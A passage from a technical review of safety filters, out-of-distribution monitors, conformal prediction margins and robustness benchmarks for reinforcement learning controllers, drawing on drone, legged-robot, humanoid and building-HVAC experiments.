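| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 (1.3 in parallel) |

The first two filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, although it could have reached the goal safely.

A discrete shield works with a list of states and actions. It uses the transition probabilities to calculate the risk that each action leads to a forbidden state, then removes actions whose risk is above a limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests with limits of 1% and 0.1% in a grid world with lava. The shielded policies committed few violations, while a policy without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. If the transition probabilities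 are uncertain, a shield can allow for a set of possible values, as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with robust Markov decision processes (MDPs). *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the probabilities from experience and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

The Simplex architecture switches to a backup controller when the plant approaches the edge of that controller's region of attraction, the region from which it can recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested it on a real rotating pendulum balanced by a small neural network. They estimated the region and calculated an index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the region's edge. A monitor switched to the backup at 1 and returned control to the network only below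 0.1, which prevented rapid alternation between the two. The backup recovered the pendulum after somebody pushed it hard.

The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and also switched if the network's output was late. The slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. To save time, Nesti and colleagues had the monitor check only the current state, without predicting the next one. A single bad command could therefore in principle have carried the pendulum beyond recovery, though they never saw this happen.

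| Filter | What it needs to know about the plant |
|---|---|
| Control barrier | A valid barrier and a model of one step |
| Predictive | A model of many steps, a backup controller and a set of states where the plant can stay safely |
| Discrete shield | A list of states and their transition probabilities, or limits on them |
| Simplex | The backup controller's region of attraction |

These filters also need an up-to-date estimate of the system's state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the estimate needs justified error limits and that the filter needs a fallback for when its calculation fails.

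### Violations, delays and lost performance

Predicting further ahead takes longer, and the plant keeps moving during the calculation. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid that used laser scanners to detect obstacles. They compared a slow predictive filter, a fast barrier filter, and a combination in which the barrier filter checked the predictive filter's commands. The table gives the percentage of trials without a collision.

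| Test | Predictive | Barrier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, 1.0 m/s | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| One ball, 1.5 m/s | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Two balls, 1.0 m/s | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| Three balls, 1.5 m/s | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Humanoid, one ball, 1.1 m/s | 60 | 100 | 100 |

The predictive filter failed because it updated too slowly. The barrier filter failed because it accounted only for the present moment and its model omitted the limits on the robot's movement. There were few trials, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of 26%, at 95% confidence.

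More computation can even cause more collisions. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a predictive filter that changes where a four-legged robot plans to put its feet. In simulation, raising the number of search rounds from one to six cut violations in the plans from 12.8 to 6.5. But planning time rose from 130 to 639 milliseconds, and the robot spent 45.8 time steps touching obstacles instead of 29.5, because the plans were out of date by the time the robot used them. All the runs on a real robot succeeded, with planning times of about 200 to 400 milliseconds, but the filter knew the position and shape of every obstacle in advance.

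Other hardware evidence is even weaker. *FAITH* (2026) demonstrates a learned filter on a humanoid but gives no violation rates for the real robot and does not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

A filter can prevent violations with little loss of performance. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with a barrier filter on six simulated cart and quadrotor tasks. The SAC policies never broke a limit that the filter covered, while SAC without a filter broke these limits in up to 58% of episodes. On the task with the 58% rate, the filter reduced the return only from 141 to 136. But a filter enforces only the limits its designer includes. In one quadrotor task it covered only the minimum altitude, and the aircraft broke other limits, such as speed and angle, on 12.6% of steps. A policy trained with a penalty for every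 violation broke none, but its return was 192, compared with 213 for the filtered policy.

Adding a filter to a policy trained without one can make the system too cautious. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore filtered actions during training and also rewarded safer ones. Their humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at run time, although this leaves nothing to check its actions if the plant changes. Training through a filter can also fail. In 4 of Kushwaha and Biron's 10 cart runs, the policy never learned. In one of them, the filter turned 55% of the action range into a single action, so training gave no signal about which of those proposals were better. Adding a small penalty for each correction solved the problem.

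### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also look for signs that the policy is outside the conditions it learned from. It calculates a score for how unusual the recent observations or actions are, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One method, random network distillation, trains a network on familiar inputs to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights. The trained network usually copies poorly on unfamiliar inputs, so a large difference between the two networks' outputs is a warning.

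Unfamiliar observations are not always dangerous. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent policies often cope with brief or mild novelty, so its monitor checks for several unfamiliar observations in a row and also measures uncertainty about the action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) builds an uncertainty check into the safety filter itself, which intervenes when its learned model is too uncertain about the next state.

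Standard failure detectors are not very accurate on real robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports the balanced accuracy of five detectors, which is the average of the share of failures they detect and the share of successful runs they don't flag. They scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on familiar tasks and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones, while guessing would score 0.5. A detector that scores 0.64 could, for example, catch 64% of failures and raise a false alarm in 36% of successful runs.

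False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs but also raises false alarms in 5% of the others, about 85% of its alarms will be false. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause needless shutdowns and teach operators to ignore the monitor. It also reports that a new signal, which compares how likely each transition is forwards and in reverse, did not improve detection.

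An alarm must also leave enough time to respond. The car in the earlier example travels 20 metres during a one-second delay, which is half its stopping distance. In the hardware tests of *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), one of the better detectors raised its alarms well before a successful run would have ended, but that does not show that the robot could still have prevented the failures.

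### Conformal prediction and its limits

Conformal prediction uses any model's past errors to set a safety margin. Engineers collect n new cases, sort the model's errors from smallest to largest, and use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, this is the 95th error. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) explains that the next error will be within this margin with probability at least 1 − α if these cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely.

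This guarantee covers only one prediction. Covering all 24 steps of a day with 95% probability by adding up the risks would require a risk of about 0.2% per step and at least 479 cases.

The guarantee also fails after the error distribution shifts. If the 99 errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, the margin is about 0.019. If a worn actuator then doubles every error, the margin covers only about 48% of them.

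A new policy can have the same effect even if the plant does not change. Kushwaha and Biron set a margin to cover 95% of their model's errors under the policy that collected the data. The margin covered 94–96% of errors on new flights by that policy, but as few as 3% under other trained policies. The original policy had varied its actions so little that the model could not separate their effects from those of the state, and its estimate of one motor's effect had the wrong sign. Recalculating the margin for a new policy restored coverage but made the margin 5 to 13 times larger, which left the actuators little room for corrections. Collecting data with more varied actions worked better, raising median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%.

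Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin during operation. After each step, the margin changes by

γ × (0.95 − c),

where c is 1 if the margin covered the error and 0 if it did not. With γ = 0.01, the margin shrinks by 0.0005 after a success and grows by 0.0095 after a miss. Over T steps, the total change is γT × (0.95 − the share of errors covered). If the margin stays within a fixed range, that share must therefore approach 95% in the long run, whatever shifts occur.

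The guarantee does not limit the damage just after a shift. If the errors jump from 0.02 to 0.12, a margin of 0.02 grows large enough to cover them only after 11 misses in a row, and any of those misses could cause a crash. Adapting the margin still helped in Kushwaha and Biron's walking and running tasks, where the model remained poor. With a fixed margin, the simulated walker broke its speed limit on 31.9% of steps and the half-cheetah on 72.3%. With a margin adapted during training, these figures fell to 2.4% and zero.

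Another approach gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions. This requires estimating how much more or less common each case has become, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as difficult when there are many variables. Its method instead limits how far a new policy can depart from one already known to be safe. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to predict how people will move in new conditions, then widen the margin to allow for the model's errors. They tested this only in a crowd simulator.

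Engineers can also test the policy and filter together. In Kushwaha and Biron's procedure, they run 300 new episodes, and the filtered policy passes if at most 8 are unsafe. They can then be 95% confident that no more than 5% of episodes are unsafe. Of 80 filtered policies, 68 passed, and none exceeded the 5% limit in 200 further episodes. The result no longer applies if the policy, filter or operating conditions change.

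### When the filter is misled too

A filter often uses the same sensors as the policy, so one fault can make both fail. In the wall example, if the sensor reads 0.1 too low, the filter lets the plant move past the wall to x = 1.1 because the reading never exceeds 1.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, showed that false position readings can make an ordinary barrier filter fail. They flew a real drone that had to stay inside a square extending 3 metres from its centre in each direction, and altered one of the drone's position readings in four ways. The drone left the square when the reading was stuck at 2.5 metres, scaled down to a quarter, or shifted by 1.5 metres. It stayed inside when they added random noise.

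The robust filter finds the states consistent with the recent readings, assuming any one sensor may be wrong, then chooses an action that is safe in all of them. It brought the drone back inside the square and kept it there in all four tests. The proof assumes a linear model, limited noise in the other sensors, at most one corrupted reading, and that there is always an action that is safe in every plausible state. When there was no such action, the drone received a command to stop.

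This protection makes the controller more cautious. If the sensor in the wall example can be wrong by up to 0.1 either way, a robust filter has to treat the wall as 0.1 closer than it appears. At a reading of 0.8, the largest permitted step falls from 0.04 to 0.02, and the plant stops at 0.9 even if the sensor is accurate. Tan and colleagues' drone also kept further from one side of the square during the shift attack.

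In the drone test, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, and the researchers altered only one of them. If both sets had come from the same faulty GPS receiver, they would have matched, and the filter could not have detected the fault by comparing them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends backups that use different algorithms or types of sensor. How sensor data is processed also matters. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests with a rolling ball, a map that simply marked each laser detection covered 11% of the occupied area, compared with 98% for their full method.

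A wrong model can be just as harmful. Kushwaha and Biron changed a simulated hovering quadrotor after training and measured the percentage of episodes in which the quadrotor broke a limit covered by the filter.

| Change | Ordinary SAC | SAC with penalty | SAC with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Action delayed by one step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant downward force | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% lighter | 61 | 0 | 26 |
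| 5% heavier | 100 | 65 | 100 |

The extra weight used half of the motors' thrust range, and the filter could not keep the aircraft above its minimum altitude. A further test replaced the filter's learned model with the simulator's equations, which were 10 to 1,000 times more accurate for the unchanged aircraft. The lighter aircraft's violation rate fell from 26% to 4%, but the heavier one still failed every time. Those equations were also based on the normal weight, so the test does not show whether a filter that accounted for the extra load could have prevented the failures.

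## How do robust methods compare when tested on the same shifts?

In most of the experiments described so far, a method's own designers chose the tasks and disturbances used to test it. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues ran 20 algorithms on common sets of tests. Policies trained for robustness scored higher on average than ordinary ones, but their lead halved as the disturbances grew, and no method was best against every kind of disturbance.

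### The main comparison

The library behind these tests, *RobustRLlib*, contains 23 algorithms: 6 standard, 15 robust, and 2 that combine robustness with a limit on safety costs. In 220 of the 273 disturbance settings, 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms controlled simulated systems in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle-control tasks. Another 44 settings apply one kind of disturbance at a time to the hopper, and the last 9 come from a test of combined disturbances.

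Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds, froze the resulting policies, and ran each policy for 20 episodes per setting. To compare tasks with different units, they converted each average return R into a score:

100 × (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min).

R_min and R_max are fixed for each task. For the hopper, R_min is −20, the return of a random policy, and R_max is 3,234, the return of an expert policy, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

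Each setting in the main comparison has one of four severity levels. For the three walking and running robots, the mildest level changes gravity, the robot's body or the strength of its actuators by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. From the mildest level to the most severe, both groups' scores fell, and the robust group's lead over the standard group narrowed from 10.3 points to 5.1. The narrower lead does not necessarily mean that robust training became less useful, because the proportional advantage would be the same if both groups' scores also halved.

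Of the 220 settings behind these figures, 212 change physical properties of the plant, such as gravity, friction, engine power or wind, and the other 8 change the policy's actions. None makes the policy's sensor readings false or late.

### How much of the lead comes from robust training?

A robust method can beat the standard group simply because it builds on a good standard algorithm, so Chen and colleagues also compared each method with its base algorithm where they could. The table gives both differences in points, with 95% intervals for the difference from the base algorithm.

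| Type of robust method | Lead over the standard group | Gain over its own base algorithm | Methods in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule or inputs | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline, altered learning rule or inputs | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
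| Offline, generative model of the plant | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

The three methods that use a generative model have the largest lead over the standard group, but they all build on implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm that did well by itself. In a fairer comparison that accounts for this, about three-quarters of their lead disappears. The online methods keep more of their lead. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed logs contain too few of the tested conditions for offline methods to gain much.

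The robust group also had a larger share of algorithms that learned online (six of 14, compared with two of six in the standard group), so any general difference between online and offline scores would affect the headline figures. The online and offline tests used partly different tasks, which could produce such a difference.

The amount of training also differed between algorithms. Those based on SAC had 1 million steps, and most of those based on PPO had 2 million. Chen and colleagues argue that this difference is justified because PPO learns less from each step. On the walker, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours. But the alternating methods, which train a policy and an adversary in turn, are also based on PPO and had about 5 million steps, as in their original release. Most offline algorithms had 1 million updates, while RORL, which makes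 the policy and its value estimates less sensitive to small changes in the readings, had 3 million on the locomotion and door-opening tasks.

Chen and colleagues name RORL as the strongest offline method and alternating training, combined with memory and a smoothness penalty, as the strongest online one. Each was trained at least as long as any other method in its group. Some of their advantage may therefore come from longer training, but the experiment does not show how much.

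The scores also don't measure the effort of tuning. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that the adversary in robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) can learn faster than the policy and destabilise training. Chen and colleagues had to adjust for this separately for each task. In one version for car racing, they updated the policy five times as often as the adversary, delayed the adversary's training by 300,000 steps, and switched its force off half the time. An engineer would have to find such settings again for a new plant.

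### What the severity levels and averages hide

The severity chosen for the test shifts favours some methods over others. Domain randomisation varied gravity, body and actuator strength by up to 10% when training the locomotion policies, and the mildest test level changes the same properties by exactly 10%, so its score at that level measures performance on familiar conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends testing on both the normal plant and settings outside the training range, because training on a wide range can make a policy cautious and imprecise even on the normal plant.

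The levels are not consistent across tasks. For a robot hand that opens a door, the first two levels both change actuator strength by 20%, once down and once up. In the maze tasks, a rule that opposes the policy's chosen action belongs to the mildest level in the online tests but the most severe in the offline tests. The fall in performance from one level to the next is therefore only a rough trend, and engineers could not use it to predict performance at a given error.

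Averaging scores across tasks hides differences in which algorithms do best on each task. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally did better at locomotion, while those that learn only from fresh experience, such as PPO, did better in the maze and at car racing. Three of the six online tasks are locomotion, and every task has equal weight in the overall score, so a benchmark with fewer locomotion tasks might rank the algorithms differently.

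Twenty episodes are also too few to reveal rare failures reliably. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of showing no failure in 20.

### No method led against every disturbance

The 44 single-disturbance settings consist of 22 disturbances to the hopper, each tested on online and offline policies. Among the online methods, domain randomisation with SAC did best against changed dynamics, which it was designed for, and against delayed actions. Alternating training with memory and the smoothness penalty, designed for false readings, did best against those and against altered actions. The best offline method also varied with the disturbance.

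Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is designed for does not reliably predict its strengths, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Both leading online methods were best against the disturbances they were designed for. The library also contains no method designed for altered actions or delay, so a method designed for something else had to lead in those tests. Still, a method's intended purpose is not enough to justify choosing it. For example, RARL also trains for changed dynamics but did not lead against them.

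The combined tests used disturbance ranges from two earlier robotics projects. On the hopper, the simulator varied friction, mass and actuator strength, pushed the torso, added noise to the motors, and delayed each action by one or two control steps of 8 milliseconds each. Changes in the dynamics lowered the score most. Delay alone lowered it by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot can fall if a correction comes late, whereas a slower machine would only drift off course.

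In the second task, a robot arm pushed an object to a target. Moving the target lowered the score by about a quarter, and changing the dynamics again lowered it the most. But the ranges were very wide. The mass of each link could be anything from 3% of its normal value to 32 times that value, so about four draws in five were off by more than a factor of two. A narrower range could have changed how the disturbances ranked.

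When all the disturbances acted together, RORL and the strongest alternating method both fell below half of their undisturbed scores on both tasks. Each combination lowered scores more than any of its disturbances did alone. Engineers therefore cannot approve a policy for use by testing one disturbance at a time.

### High scores without safety

Chen and colleagues also ran five PPO-based algorithms on two more demanding simulated robots, with three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition. In one task, a Franka robot arm had to open a drawer more than 30 centimetres while keeping its total penalty for straining its joint limits below 20 per episode. The test conditions included friction, masses, damping and delays outside the training ranges.

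Domain randomisation and SPiDR, one of the two methods with a safety limit, both opened the drawer in about 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR kept within the joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes and domain randomisation in none. This gap is less surprising given that domain randomisation trained without the joint-limit cost, but it still shows that a policy can complete the task almost every time while exceeding a safety limit in every episode. SPiDR also used more computation, because it compared each step with eight additional simulations that did not count towards the matched training budget.

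The other task was walking with a Unitree G1 humanoid. The two policies with the highest returns under unfamiliar conditions stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

A final test examined a vision-language-action policy, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues further trained one such model, π0.5, on demonstrations of two robot arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. In simulation, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. The size of the change in an image was a poor predictor of the harm. The blur changed pixel values by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and did almost no harm.

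The test measured how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not how often the robot inserted the battery. It also covered only one model, with no robust alternative for comparison. But its severity levels have a stronger empirical basis than those in most tests, because logs from the physical robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and command errors of 0.020 radians, which both correspond to the second of the four levels.

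### Robust-Gymnasium and RoAd-RL

In two other benchmarks, robustness also depended heavily on the task. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025) offers more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the plant. However, its experiments tested each of ten algorithms on only one or a few tasks, so the results do not form a common ranking.

On the half-cheetah, PPO's return fell quickly as random noise in its readings or actions grew, and fell further when the noise was added only after training. In two robot-arm tasks where the positions and colours of objects changed together, a method designed to handle misleading correlations did better than alternating training. This fits the idea that methods do best on the problems they were designed for, though the comparison included only three methods. One algorithm with a safety limit did better with disturbances than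 without them, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that moderate noise can help training.

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, studied defences that engineers can add to a policy after training. They tested every combination of six policies, four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence conditions (seven defences and no defence). Each of the 192 combinations ran for 600 episodes across five disturbance budgets, or 115,200 episodes in total. The table shows results for three of the policies, scaled so that 1 is the average return without attack or defence. The two SAC policies faced an attack that improves its disturbance over ten steps. The third policy is a deep Q-network, which chooses from a list of actions by estimated value, and it faced a single-step attack.

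| Defence | Lunar lander, SAC | Motorway driving, SAC | Lunar lander, deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 1.004 | 0.793 |
| Average of the last three readings | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.805 |
| Median of the last five readings | 0.656 | 0.546 | 0.794 |
| Added random noise | 0.556 | 1.003 | 0.728 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.346 | 0.979 | 0.547 |
| Clipping unusual readings | −0.846 | 0.302 | −0.453 |
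| Replacing suspicious readings | −0.634 | 0.170 | −2.018 |

Several defences did far more harm than the attacks. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, but in their own motorway driving results, the attack did no harm and averaging removed almost half of the return. One likely reason is that an average of three readings is about one step out of date.

Scores near or above 1 also need careful interpretation. The lander policy trained with PPO scored up to 1.47 under attack without any defence, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to the policy being so weak that noise sometimes improved its performance. The PPO driving policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence in their results, probably because it made little use of its observations.

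The benchmarks are hard to combine because Mohan and colleagues did not test any policy trained against disturbances, and Chen and colleagues did not test added defences of this kind. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022), an older and much smaller comparison, found that ordinary PPO often matched or beat two methods with adversaries at balancing a pole. This suggests that a method labelled "robust" may not be more robust in practice. In some of those tests, SAC scored well because it failed quickly and the scoring formula divided by the number of steps completed.

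### Few tests search for the worst case

Only 16 of the 273 settings in *RobustRLlib* are adversarial. Twelve follow a fixed rule, such as subtracting part of the chosen action or rotating its direction. The other four search for a false reading that changes the policy's action as much as possible, within a limit of 0.02 or 0.05. None trains an adversary against the finished policy. The search requires a network without memory, but the leading method against false readings has memory, so it is unclear how severely the search tested it.

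By contrast, the tests by Andam and colleagues described earlier used thousands of adversaries per policy. The benchmark scores should therefore not count as estimates of worst-case return.

Gu and colleagues used a language model as the adversary. It received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, then chose the false reading to give the policy. On the ant task, this reduced PPO's return more than random noise from the same range did. The model does not search for the most harmful reading, so a stronger attack may well exist.

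*Keep on Going* (2025) compared domain randomisation with adversarial training for humanoid control, using the same kinds and sizes of disturbance in simulation. Random disturbances had no effect on the success rate of adversarially trained policies. Policies trained with randomisation still failed under a learned attack, a weakness that a test with random disturbances alone would have missed.

### Measured results from physical systems

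All the benchmark scores above come from simulators. Tests on physical robots support randomisation, but also show that it may not be enough. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that cart-pole policies trained without randomisation had lower training losses but could not swing the physical pole anywhere near upright. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which randomisation alone failed to transfer a policy to a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to model the actuators better, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty.

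SPiDR, the method that did well on the simulated drawer, has also worked on two kinds of physical robot after training only in simulation. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its policies stayed within their safety limits on both, while policies trained with ordinary randomisation often did not, and that task performance was as good or better. The method adds a penalty wherever the randomised simulators predict different next states. Its guarantee requires this penalty to be at least as large as the harm from the simulators' errors. If every simulator omits the same effect, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty can then be too small.

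In buildings, the field evidence measures energy use and comfort under whatever conditions occurred. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each type of controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with the ordinary thermostat, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of heating energy after correcting for weather (95% interval 2.6% to 38.3%). Model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the house, saved 18.1% (95% interval 4.4% to 30.9%). The difference was not statistically significant.

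Much of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C, compared with 19.1 °C under predictive control and 19.9 °C in ordinary operation, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the savings were 8.0% for reinforcement learning and 11.3% for predictive control, and the difference was again not significant. The comparison also rests on 23 days of data per controller, collected in different winters.

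The trial exposed faults that the benchmarks test separately. The controller planned how much power to use, but the heat pump accepted only a temperature setting, so actual power use sometimes differed greatly from the plan. The controller and the thermostat also measured temperature in different places. As the controller kept learning from these data, its model came to imply that sunshine cooled the house.

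Mulayim and colleagues left out days with communication problems or less than 20 hours of operation. That is reasonable for estimating energy savings, but it removes some of the days that matter most for robustness. They also cite a test in a commercial building in which controller failures often came from communication errors rather than the algorithms.

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a two-month trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a building whose concrete structure stores heat and cold. A SAC policy trained on a simplified model controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. In simulation, the same approach had used 29% more energy than an ideal predictive controller. Because the baselines differ, these results do not show how much performance the policy lost in moving to the real building.

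The strongest measured result for data centres is still the live cooling trial by Zhan and colleagues. These building and data-centre results show that learned controllers can work in real operation, but not how much robust training helps. Measuring that would require testing an ordinary policy and a robust one under the same faults. None of these field results comes from a power grid.

### Controllers still waiting to take control

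Some recent systems run on real equipment without yet controlling it. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller installed for 104 cooling and ventilation units in a hotel. The controller works in shadow mode, receiving live data and recording what it would do while the existing system operates the valves. The project therefore has no measured effect on comfort or energy.

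Its first version trained in a simulator built from the hotel's own records. The existing controller opened valves when rooms were hot, so open valves coincided with heat in the records. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. Ali and colleagues abandoned the simulator, and the second version learns each night from recorded operation.

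Data-centre researchers face a similar obstacle. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, describes experiments on a live supercomputer as infeasible and too expensive. It proposes testing in simulation, then with real control hardware, then in shadow mode, before gradually handing over control.

Ali and colleagues set out five levels of evidence: comparison in a simulator, checks against past records, shadow operation, a trial in which the controller runs the building, and certified savings. After replaying 60 days of data, they judged their controller fit for a trial, but concluded that only a trial could show whether it performs better than the existing system.
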